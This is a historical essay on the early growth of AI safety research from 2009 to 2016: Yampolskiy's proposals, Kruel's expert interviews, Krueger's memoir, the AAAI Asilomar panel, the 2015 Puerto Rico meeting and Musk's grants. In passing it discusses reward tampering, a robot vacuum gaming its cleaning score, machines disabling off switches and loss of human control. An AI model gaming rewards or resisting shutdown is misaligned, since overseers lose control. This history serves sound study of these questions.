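The researchers who modelled reward tampering found a receptive audience at AGI conferences, but ordinary computer science departments were harder to persuade. Roman Yampolskiy took up the subject as an assistant professor at the University of Louisville, and David Krueger as a master's student in Montreal.

### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

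In October 2011, at a conference in Greece on the philosophy and theory of AI, Yampolskiy proposed a new field called "AI safety engineering". The printed version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy 2013), complained that most papers on machine ethics were purely philosophical and did little more than argue over which moral code to give machines. No code could satisfy everyone, because people disagree about ethics. A machine that was only as moral as a person would sometimes behave immorally, and he thought nobody should accept that from a machine.

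He told Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI in a 2013 interview that a machine with the power to make moral decisions about people would be like an immortal dictator, because people could neither punish it nor take the power back. He wanted engineers to treat an AI system as a product for which they were liable, and to ask only whether it strictly followed its formal specification. For example, a military drone might find possible targets by itself but leave the decision to fire to a person.

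His first objection also applies to his own plan, since somebody has to write the specification. He wanted machines to obey the law, and laws differ between countries as moral codes do. But countries have parliaments and courts to settle what the law is, and no such body exists for ethics.

Yampolskiy's "grand challenge" for the field was to find safety mechanisms that would still work after a machine had redesigned itself thousands of times. If each redesign has a 99.9% chance of leaving the mechanism intact, the chance that it still works after 1,000 redesigns is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Keeping that chance at 99% would require a failure rate of only about one in 100,000 per redesign. He therefore wanted every generation of the machine to produce a proof of its own safety that people could check.

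He also called AGI research unethical because AGI might make humanity extinct and because the machines might suffer. The second reason conflicts with his later claim in the same paper that robots should have no rights because machines cannot feel pain. He proposed review boards like those in medicine, which would allow research on narrow tasks and could deny funding to work that might lead to AGI. Such a board would have found it hard to tell the two apart. In 2012, for example, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won a contest with a neural network that labelled photographs. The task was narrow, but the win started the boom in neural networks that led to today's general-purpose systems.

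### The argument with Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser thought safety engineering might be enough for limited machines but not for fully autonomous ones, which would have to want what people want. He and Louie Helm had argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that superintelligence needs a machine ethics, and recommended basing it on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

Yampolskiy agreed that engineering would fail for autonomous machines, but thought machine ethics would fail too. He said that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and that a superintelligence might treat its fondness for people as a bias to get rid of, much as many people who learn as children to serve God give up that goal when they grow up and meet new evidence.

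Muehlhauser, a former Christian, answered that rationality is relative to an agent's goals, so a machine whose final goal was human flourishing would not find that goal irrational. People change their goals because they are not built as rational agents. This is a good reply for the idealised agents Omohundro described, but Muehlhauser admitted that the first powerful AIs might not be built that way, in which case Yampolskiy's comparison with people may be the better guide.

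When asked in the 2013 interview whether any workable option was left, Yampolskiy said he saw no permanent, completely safe one. He did not expect to persuade the world to refrain from building autonomous machines, and he thought the first AGI might be built in somebody's garage. This view was much gloomier than his earlier challenge. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014, first published online in 2012), he and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, had also called for machines that would provably keep human-friendly values. In the interview, he said that no such proof was possible.

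### Who named "AI safety"?

Yampolskiy has claimed that he coined the term "AI safety", but his own paper is evidence against this. He introduced "AI Safety Engineering" as a new name, yet in the same paragraph he described "a common theme in AI safety research", as if readers already knew the shorter phrase. He also credited the Singularity Institute's advocacy with helping to bring "the topic of AI safety" into mainstream publications, and cited Diana Gordon's work from 1998 as an early contribution.

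Others were using very similar words. At the AGI conference in August 2011, two months before the meeting in Greece, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon gave a talk with "AGI safety technique" in its title. Yampolskiy can fairly claim the longer name, but "AI safety" is such an obvious combination of two common words that several people probably used it independently. He helped to spread it, and he called for specialised journals and conferences on AI safety about five years before machine-learning conferences held their first workshops on the subject.

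### A second subject for a biometrics researcher

Yampolskiy had joined Louisville in 2008 and worked mainly on behavioural biometrics, identifying people by how they act. He had more than 100 publications by the time of the interview, so his standing in the department did not depend on his views about superintelligence. He also drew on his own field in the paper on safety engineering, suggesting that experts who vetted questions for a superintelligence could learn from research on recognising robots and avatars. He cited ten works on the subject, most of which he had co-written.

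There is little evidence that work on AI safety harmed Roman Yampolskiy's career. The University of Louisville later gave him tenure, and he spent time as a visiting fellow at MIRI. If he lost grants or colleagues' respect because of the work, though, there would probably be little record of it.

His book on superintelligence shows how little institutional support existed. He raised money for it on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo, where anyone who paid $64 could become an editor and receive an early draft to correct and, later, a signed copy. He said this option was as popular as ordering a digital copy.

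### Alexander Kruel asks the experts

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who had no academic post, began emailing scientists to ask what they thought of the risks of AI. He published the answers on LessWrong, where he was known as XiXiDu. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series from 2011 to 2013. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 respondents. Most worked on AI, but the list also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel wrote to Marvin Minsky first and got no reply.

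Kruel asked when machines would match people, how quickly they might then improve themselves, how likely they were to cause human extinction, and whether researchers should make AI "provably friendly" before building AGI. The table gives answers from late 2011 and early 2012, which Kruel published in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* and *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*.

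| Respondent | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Vastly superhuman within five years of that? | Human extinction from badly made AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 2050 | 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Michael Littman | 2062 | 1% | "Epsilon", or almost zero |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2030 | Depends on the price of computing | Unlikely but not inconceivable |
| Pei Wang | 2030 | Not convinced it is possible | Declined to give a probability |
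| Paul Cohen | No date | Within months, once a machine understands what it reads | Near zero |
| Hector Levesque | "No idea" | A good chance | Low |
| Peter Bentley | Called the phrase largely meaningless | "It won't happen" | Extremely unlikely |

Two respondents in the summer of 2011 were less reassuring. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber, who wanted to build an "optimal scientist", rated the risk of extinction as "low for the next few months". Shane Legg, by then at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate.

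These researchers disagreed far more about how fast machines would improve than about whether machines would kill everyone. Estimates by Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, imply at least a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of superhuman machines by 2055, but he put the risk of extinction this century at only 0.01%. For both to hold, no more than about one in 4,500 of the futures with such machines by 2055 can end in extinction. Readers on LessWrong noticed the tension. This may be because Nilsson had redefined the question. He asked when machines would do 80% of human jobs as well as people do, and a machine could pass that test without being able to take over. He still thought that work on making AI friendly should start at once and grow as AGI came closer.

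The word "provably" made the answers to one of Kruel's questions hard to interpret. Wang compared the idea to asking the Wright brothers for a proof that aeroplanes were safe before they built one, and Hall compared it to demanding proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin. Littman answered no because he thought a proof was impossible. All three rejected the demand for proof, but this does not show that they opposed research on safety. Kruel later asked instead how important it was to study the risks before building such a machine. In LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, he defended the questions as neutral and pointed out that he had twice asked the community to improve them.

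Several readers thought Kruel might be doing harm. One worried that loaded questions would make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about risk. The comments beneath the interviews could be unkind, and one respondent said, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Some readers complained that the experts seemed not to know Omohundro's paper on AI drives. Kruel had read it and was unconvinced. He thought Omohundro had assumed his conclusion by assuming a machine that takes every goal to its logical extreme.

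Because Kruel chose whom to write to and many people may not have replied, the interviews cannot show how common each opinion was. Choosing different researchers could produce almost any result. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, published on 24 May 2015, Krakovna (2015) recommended a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found many eminent researchers who took the risks seriously. Four days later, in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, Polhemus (2015) drew attention to an article in which Ramez Naam drew on the views of Littman and three other researchers. Littman said in the article that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic.

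### Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI research largely because he feared human extinction. In late 2012 he was thinking of giving up on a career in music when he watched Hinton's free online course on neural networks. He had thought machines as capable as people were probably a century away, and now thought it might be a couple of decades. In 2013 he joined the University of Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio led one of the few large groups working on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

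Krueger described what followed in a 2026 memoir. He had expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing people, or had not thought about it. Mostly they had not thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He says he does not remember the conversation well.

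A longer argument took place by email after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, when newspapers were full of simplified versions of it. Bengio had gone on Radio-Canada to play down the danger. He posted the broadcast to the group's mailing list with an article that criticised an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the letter's list of research priorities lacked urgency, and that political change mattered even more than research because competition would push countries and companies to take risks.

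His message drew 66 replies, of which he wrote 21 and Bengio 11. He quoted *Corrigibility* on the unsolved problem of the off switch. He also recommended Kruel's interviews as a source of researchers' opinions, so the interviews had reached at least one person inside a leading laboratory.

Krueger reproduces his own first message, which makes it good evidence of what he thought at the time. The only source for Bengio's side is Krueger's memory. He recalls Bengio blaming the concern on people who "read too much science fiction", and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. The whale comparison is a fair objection to predicting machine intelligence from the amount of hardware alone, as Bostrom came close to doing in 1998, but it does not address the argument that a machine that is already very capable might have the wrong goals.

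Krueger says that virtually everyone he spoke to in those years mocked him or called him crazy. He has spent his career on this subject and wrote after opinion had moved towards his view, so he has some reason to remember the opposition as foolish. But a professor answered his emails eleven times when he was a master's student, which suggests serious discussion as well as mockery.

### The sceptics' reasons

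Andrew Ng made the best-known sceptical remark in March 2015, at a conference held by the chip company Nvidia. He said there might be killer robots in the far future, but that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem, though people often quote the remark as a claim that the danger is imaginary. He endorsed long-term research that December, which is consistent with this point.

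The comparison with overpopulation on Mars works only if the danger will develop slowly enough for people to respond. A Mars colony would take generations to fill up, and its residents could see the population growing. Nilsson gave machines a 50% chance of going from human-level to superhuman ability within days. Many sceptics thought human-level AI was distant, but their own estimates did not always put it very far away. Littman told Kruel in 2011 that human-level AI was as likely as not by 2062, when a student who was 25 at the time of his answer would be 76. Six years later Littman was still unpersuaded, and he expected machines to match people eventually but thought this was very far off, according to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017).

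A better argument for waiting was that researchers had no such system to study. Cohen told Kruel that people could not go further until they had solved problems such as vision and reading. Wang thought an AI's behaviour would depend heavily on its experience, so people would have to educate it to be friendly and could not guarantee this in the design. Later events partly supported both, because companies built neural networks that learn from data, not the proof-based machines MIRI had studied.

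But some of the problems already existed in simple forms. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and other researchers, several of them at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase on the way to its goal or cheat to get its reward. Weld and Etzioni had written about harmful side effects in 1994, and Ring and Orseau about reward tampering in 2011. By 2016, machine-learning researchers could run experiments on both problems with the methods they used every day.

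William Uther, another of Kruel's respondents, questioned the idea of runaway improvement in intelligence. If a laboratory with 50 researchers is more intelligent than one person, he asked, why have laboratories not designed ever better laboratories until their intelligence exploded? If a laboratory is not more intelligent, perhaps no machine will ever be much more intelligent than people either. His challenge to Good's argument is a good one because it uses a case that people can observe. Hall's answers to Kruel contain a possible reply. He suggested making 20,000 copies of a human-level AI and organising them like Google or Apple. The owner of a program can copy it as often as the hardware allows, which a laboratory cannot do with its best scientist.

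Uther also expected trouble to look more like the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods, than like the film *The Terminator*. He found this less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone, although Wiener had feared this kind of accident. Uther added that an off switch was not hard to build, which is true, but he left out the reasons a machine might have to disable it.

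Some researchers feared for the reputation of their field. Littman said that after every demonstration of a learning robot, someone asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer in *The Terminator*. He compared the question to being asked whether he had stopped beating his wife, and said it ended all useful discussion. IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from an Icelandic AI institute, presented two of Kruel's interviews as a way to dispel misconceptions. Krueger suspects a similar motive among the leaders of deep learning, whose methods had begun to work after years of neglect. Researchers who wanted to protect their field could still have been right about the danger. Their fear for the field also had some basis, since Yampolskiy had proposed denying funds to AGI research or banning it.

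Others thought the subject took attention away from more pressing harms. Uther considered global warming far more important, and Cohen worried about wars over water and land. In 2015 Ng said that talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that machines would take. The next year Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar case in The New York Times about discrimination by existing software, such as a Google program that had labelled photographs of black people as gorillas.

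This was not a strong objection, because only a small number of people worked on long-term safety in 2016 and they used little of the field's money or staff. Uther thought the work worthwhile for a few researchers, though not urgent. Alexander concluded from his review that sceptics and believers differed mostly in tone, because both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. That was true of Uther and Ng, but not of Bentley, who called the discussion silly.

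Few sceptics set out their case at length, and the early arguments for concern were not tested as thoroughly as they might have been. Ben Garfinkel of Oxford, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, thought some years later that these arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and effort they had attracted, and that very few sceptical experts had fully engaged with them.

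### From mockery to politeness

By 2016 Krueger was getting a different reception. He recalls telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work in computer vision or another field. When he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs people avoid discussing.

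Krueger credits the change to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to the first workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference. Stuart Russell had been warning about the problem in public since 2013, but Krueger remembers deep-learning researchers dismissing him as a specialist in outdated methods. Once researchers were at least polite about the subject, people could work on safety without giving up a career in machine learning. Krueger later became a professor and helped establish the British government's institute for AI safety, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

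### Bengio's change of view

Bengio's opinion also changed in this period, though not as much. Krueger recalls that Bengio at first called the concern nonsense, but fairly quickly came to call it valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems. This fits what Bengio told MIT Technology Review in January 2016, that some people were grossly overestimating the progress AI had made.

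Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, which Krueger had initiated, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told the BBC that month that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. In his June 2023 essay *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would like somebody to convince him there was no need to worry, and that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade.

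That would date his interest to about the year Krueger arrived in Montreal. The remark about science fiction is consistent with this, since a person can find a subject interesting and still think the danger remote. By his own account, he had misjudged the speed of progress. This suggests that distance was a sincere reason for his earlier scepticism, and not only an excuse to protect deep learning. It was still a weak reason, because even one of the people who knew the technology best could not tell how much time was left.

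By 2024 Bengio and Krueger were publishing together on the possibility of people irreversibly losing control of autonomous AI. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own. In his 2026 memoir, Krueger calls Bengio, his former supervisor, an ardent advocate for dealing with the risks they once argued about.

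## Two meetings on the long-term risks of AI, 2009 and 2015

Kruel's interviews and Krueger's memories are evidence of what individual researchers thought, and two meetings show what researchers thought as a group. In 2009 a panel of the AAAI doubted that people would ever lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. In January 2015 several of the panel's members went to Puerto Rico to meet the people whose warnings they had doubted. Ten days after the meeting ended, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research.

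### The Asilomar panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the panel in 2008 as president of the AAAI and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said computer scientists would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. Like Martin Rees, he compared the technologists' hopes to belief in the Rapture.

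AAAI lists 25 members of the panel. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of moving genes between organisms. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, but also because of the 1975 meeting. They added that the two situations were very different. The biologists had recently halted some experiments because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

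The panel divided the work among three groups:

| Group | Chair | What it discussed | Research it thought worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | David McAllester | Intelligence explosions and loss of control | Ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems |
| Shorter-term problems | Milind Tambe | Privacy, criminal uses, teamwork between people and machines | Machines that explain their reasoning, and defences against malware that learns |
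| Ethics and law | David Waltz | Liability for machines' decisions, machines that appear to have feelings | Joint work with lawyers, ethicists and psychologists |

The interim report describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Some panelists still wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, to help judge how likely each was.

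The control group also suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This conflicts with its suggestion of research, because anyone who thought the research necessary would presumably have waited for the results before reassuring the public. Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the scientists felt comfortable, apart from their remarks about slow progress. Their summary was only an interim one, but AAAI's page on the panel still has no final report.

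The word "overall" also hides some disagreement. McAllester, who chaired the control group, discussed the singularity that July with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009), who described the conversation on his blog. McAllester said computers would definitely out-think people eventually, and that this could happen within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself repeatedly in a "chain reaction". Fortnow disagreed because he believed people think in ways computers never can. McAllester's opinion was close to Good's, but a reader of the interim report would not guess that the chair of the group held it.

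### Nobody from the safety organisations

None of the panel's 25 members came from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from their own field, machine ethics, had attended either. The panel read earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but no one who had spent years defending the argument was there to answer objections.

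Some of the panel's members had worked on safety. Tambe had put safety constraints into the office assistants at the University of Southern California. Diana Spears, writing as Diana Gordon, had published work on rechecking agents that learn. Oren Etzioni, who wrote the 1994 call to arms with Daniel Weld, was also a member but did not attend the meeting. The panel reviewed such research as a modern version of Asimov's laws. Its members therefore knew about safety as a problem of ordinary software, which may be one reason they saw no need for alarm.

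Six panelists joined Horvitz and Selman to present highlights at an hour-long session of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). The New York Times interviewed some participants ten days later. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said he had gone to Asilomar very optimistic about AI, and that the meeting had made him want to speak out, above all about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others collected.

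The panel's most lasting result was a study planned to run for a century. In early 2014 Horvitz proposed to Stanford University that a committee examine the effects of AI every five years, and Stanford agreed that June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed 18 topics for the study, including loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether such a loss was possible, how it might happen and what research would make it less likely. He also asked whether premature anxiety might slow down valuable work. He wanted the risks studied even if the fears were unwarranted, because research might show that the feared outcomes could not happen. His proposal is more open to these concerns than the 2009 report, but still far from Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's view.

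### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old and had only volunteers when it organised the conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark of MIT was the institute's president. Jaan Tallinn, who had also given money to the Singularity Institute, helped pay for the meeting, with support from CSER at Cambridge.

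The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They did not announce the meeting until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong. This made it easier for professors and company executives to attend without appearing to endorse Yudkowsky's opinions. It also means later readers have the programme and many of the slides, but hardly any record of the arguments.

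The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names 79 people in the group photograph. They include Yudkowsky and Nate Soares from MIRI, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong from Oxford, the three founders of DeepMind, and Bill Hibbard and Laurent Orseau, who had modelled reward tampering. The group also included economists, lawyers and Wendell Wallach, who had noted the absence of machine ethics in 2009. Five of the 79 had sat on the AAAI panel: Selman, Mitchell, Tom Dietterich, Margaret Boden and David Parkes. Horvitz is not in the photograph, but he and Selman served on the organising committee.

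Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks at a Sunday session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky, Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan and Vernor Vinge joined the panel discussion. Other sessions covered jobs, law and when human-level AI might arrive.

The 2015 meeting changed who was talking to whom, but it is weaker evidence that researchers had changed their minds. The AAAI had chosen 25 researchers from its own profession, while the 2015 organisers invited many people because they were already concerned. If the organisers had invited the same people in 2009, many would probably have expressed alarm then too.

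### A letter that sceptics could sign

The institute circulated an open letter at the meeting and published it on 12 January. The four-paragraph letter praises the possible benefits of AI and calls for research on making it "robust and beneficial". More than 150 people signed early, including the leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the total eventually passed 8,000.

Tegmark wanted a text that both sides could accept. Some signatories thought superintelligence might end humanity, while Etzioni, who also signed, thought one-sided reporting of the risks had damaged the field's reputation. Signing therefore showed support for research on making AI do what people intend, which hardly anyone in the profession opposed, but not necessarily a belief that machines would take over. The vague wording attracted more signatories, but it also explains why Krueger thought the project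 lacked urgency.

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark drafted a longer document to go with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, presented it as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work. They divided the technical problems into four:

- *Verification* asks whether engineers built the system right, meaning according to its specification.
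- *Validity* asks whether they built the right system, since one that meets its specification may still do harm.
- *Security* concerns deliberate tampering by outsiders.
- *Control* asks whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong.

A proof that a system is safe typically has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". For example, engineers might prove that a warehouse robot will never hit anyone (ψ) as long as nobody moves faster than two metres a second (φ). The proof doesn't apply if a worker runs. The robot could also satisfy ψ while trapping someone behind a stack of boxes.

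Russell and his co-authors illustrated the second kind of failure with a robot vacuum cleaner from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. The robot can empty its own container, and its owner tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the flat holds 100 grams of dirt, the robot scores 100 for cleaning once, but it can score 1,000 by tipping the dirt back onto the floor and collecting it nine more times. The owner should have asked for a clean floor. Wiener had made the same point about bottles, but this example was part of an agenda that thousands of people had endorsed.

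The document argues that just as people insure their homes although fires are rare, society can reasonably spend a modest amount on AI safety if there is a non-negligible chance of machines that might surpass people in most intellectual work. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an insurer nearly always pays after a fire, whereas research may discover nothing useful. A project with a 1% chance of preventing a disaster resembles a policy that pays one claim in a hundred, so both the size of the danger and the chance that the work will help matter.

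The document argues against ruling out such machines and cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do every job within 25 years was just as confident, and wrong in the other direction. Both examples support some investment under uncertainty, but they don't establish how much.

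### Ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk announced his gift. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted him as saying that leading AI researchers considered safety important, and that he agreed and was therefore committing the money. The letter cannot have been his whole reason, because he was already an adviser to both the Future of Life Institute and CSER and had praised Bostrom's book. But it allowed him to present the gift as support for a request from AI researchers, rather than as a response to his own private worry.

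The institute set aside $6 million for a first round of grants. Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 applicants requested a total of roughly $100 million. Reviewers invited the strongest quarter, about 75, to submit full proposals, and 37 of them won grants. About one in eight applicants succeeded, and the grants covered about 7% of the money requested. Many applicants must already have been able to do related work, since they had only a few weeks to prepare.

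Open Philanthropy thought that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also describes a condition on Musk's gift, which the institute had to spend evenly at $2 million a year for three years. If $500,000 of the first year's money had gone to one-year projects, the institute would have had $500,000 left over in each of the next two years, with no project from that round to spend it on. The extra money solved this problem.

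The institute announced awards of about $7 million in July 2015. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million, which may be the amount it finally paid. Based on the later figure, the average award was about $176,000 for up to three years. According to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy got $1.5 million and a study of how to keep weapons under human control got $136,000. The smallest award was $20,000.

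The projects reflected disagreement about what would help. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned to write software for machines that reason about their own modifications, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. The Swiss institute IDSIA, where Legg had studied, won a grant for a nearly opposite approach. It argued that proofs about such modifications rest on unrealistic assumptions, and that a machine should instead make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that work well in practice. Funding both was sensible because there was little evidence about which method would suit future machines.

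Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed a machine that would do what its human operator would have chosen if consulted. Such a household robot would not ask before every action, but it would leave a vase alone if it predicted that its owner would object to moving it. Christiano noted that the robot might predict its owner wrongly, and that a more advanced machine might face decisions too complicated for any owner to judge.

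Several members of the 2009 panel also won grants. Manuela Veloso, for example, planned to make AI systems explain their decisions, as the panel had recommended. Dietterich wanted learning systems to detect situations their designers had not foreseen and to act cautiously in them. Other teams studied employment, forecasting and law. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented, perhaps partly because some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn. Reviewers had advised finalists to ask for less than $100,000, and those who withdrew may have thought that too little to justify writing a long proposal.

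The same few people had several roles. Dewey, for instance, had helped write the research priorities and was running much of the grant round while working for Bostrom's institute, which shared the largest award. Representatives of Open Philanthropy, a funder, attended the final review meeting and thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, favouring neither university researchers nor the existing safety organisations. That is reassuring, but Open Philanthropy also disclosed many friendships between its own staff and applicants. In a field this small, almost anyone able to judge the proposals would have known some of the applicants.

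### What had changed in six years

In the slides for his Puerto Rico talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled the general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. By 2015, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

His main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that required someone to supply a description of the world. These methods could now get that description from cameras and microphones. Deep learning had made this possible, and Selman noted that his colleagues had not predicted it, since many had given up on neural networks. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale new to the field.

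This is good evidence because Selman had led the earlier panel and was speaking to people who could have contradicted him. Faster progress also removed the reason he and Horvitz had given in 2009 for not worrying. But faster progress does not fully explain the change, because the people most responsible for it were among the least worried. As Krueger remembers it, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known leaders of deep learning, all played down the danger at the time. None of the three is in the Puerto Rico photograph, but Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever is.

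Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) led people who had noticed the progress to ask about control in particular, and it also reached wealthy readers. But it can hardly have started the change among computer scientists, because Legg had written about the danger in 2008 and Russell had begun speaking about it publicly in 2013.

Russell was important because nobody could credibly say he did not understand AI. Students around the world learned the subject from the textbook he wrote with Norvig, in which the two had long asked what would happen if AI succeeded. He raised the question on a panel at the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In an April 2014 article, he, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and another physicist argued that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". He then gave the talk on long-term AI at the Puerto Rico meeting.

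Russell's reputation did not persuade everyone. Krueger recalls that deep-learning researchers in his part of the field dismissed Russell as "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", the programs of hand-written rules and logic that came before machine learning. The label was a poor description of someone whose research priorities discussed learning systems at length. It was also irrelevant, because a neural network that collects the same dirt ten times has the same fault as a rule-based program that does. Still, these researchers' methods had just beaten the older ones, so they had little reason to take advice from a man they associated with the older approach.

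Progress in deep learning probably mattered most to AI researchers. Without it, Selman and Horvitz would have had little reason to reopen a question they thought they had dealt with. Bostrom's book probably mattered more to donors, and Russell made it easier for cautious professors to attend. None of this would have produced a grant round without the Future of Life Institute, which brought the people together in one hotel and had a letter ready for them to sign. The credit can't be divided exactly, because the recent progress also helped sell the book and persuade people to listen to Russell.

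### How small the field was

Two budgets account for most of the money spent on controlling advanced AI before 2015. MIRI spent about $0.95 million in 2014. The Oxford Martin School's grant for 2012–2014 gave Bostrom's institute about £0.4 million a year, or roughly $0.65 million at the time. Together they come to about $1.6 million for 2014. The $7 million in new grants added about $2.3 million a year if it was spent evenly over three years.

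People are harder to count. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the booklet of participants' biographies, describes Fallenstein and Katja Grace at MIRI and Armstrong and Dewey at Oxford as researchers on these questions. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom bring the total to seven. Another method is to divide the $1.6 million by $100,000, a rough guess at the yearly cost of one person with an office and some administration. That gives 16 people, some of whom were managers or fundraisers.

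| | 2014 | Each year of the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | About $1.6 million | Up to $3.9 million |
| Full-time researchers | 7 to 16 | Perhaps 15 to 35 |

These figures could easily be wrong by half, but by any count the whole field was smaller than many single university departments. They include Oxford's work on other subjects and the grants for employment and weapons. They leave out Russell's salary, any safety work inside DeepMind and all research on making ordinary software reliable, which would make the total many times larger. The second column assumes that older budgets stayed the same and that new grants did not replace other donations. The headcount is the least reliable figure, because many winners were professors who kept their other research. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her project's $49,310 grant, with $8,700 from Oxford, would pay for one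 part-time researcher until September 2016 and a little more.

By 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research, according to an estimate by Stephen McAleese, who added up the staff of the organisations he could find. His estimate leaves out university researchers who do similar work under another name, and it relies on guesses about the size of each group. Even so, the field has clearly grown. The Future of Life Institute had no paid staff when it ran the 2015 grants. It now has more than 35 full-time staff, according to its website, about as many people as the whole field may have employed after that first round. The institute also has some influence on governments. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companion apps. This subject is closer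 to the AAAI panel's worries about machines that seem to have feelings than to its discussion of an intelligence explosion.
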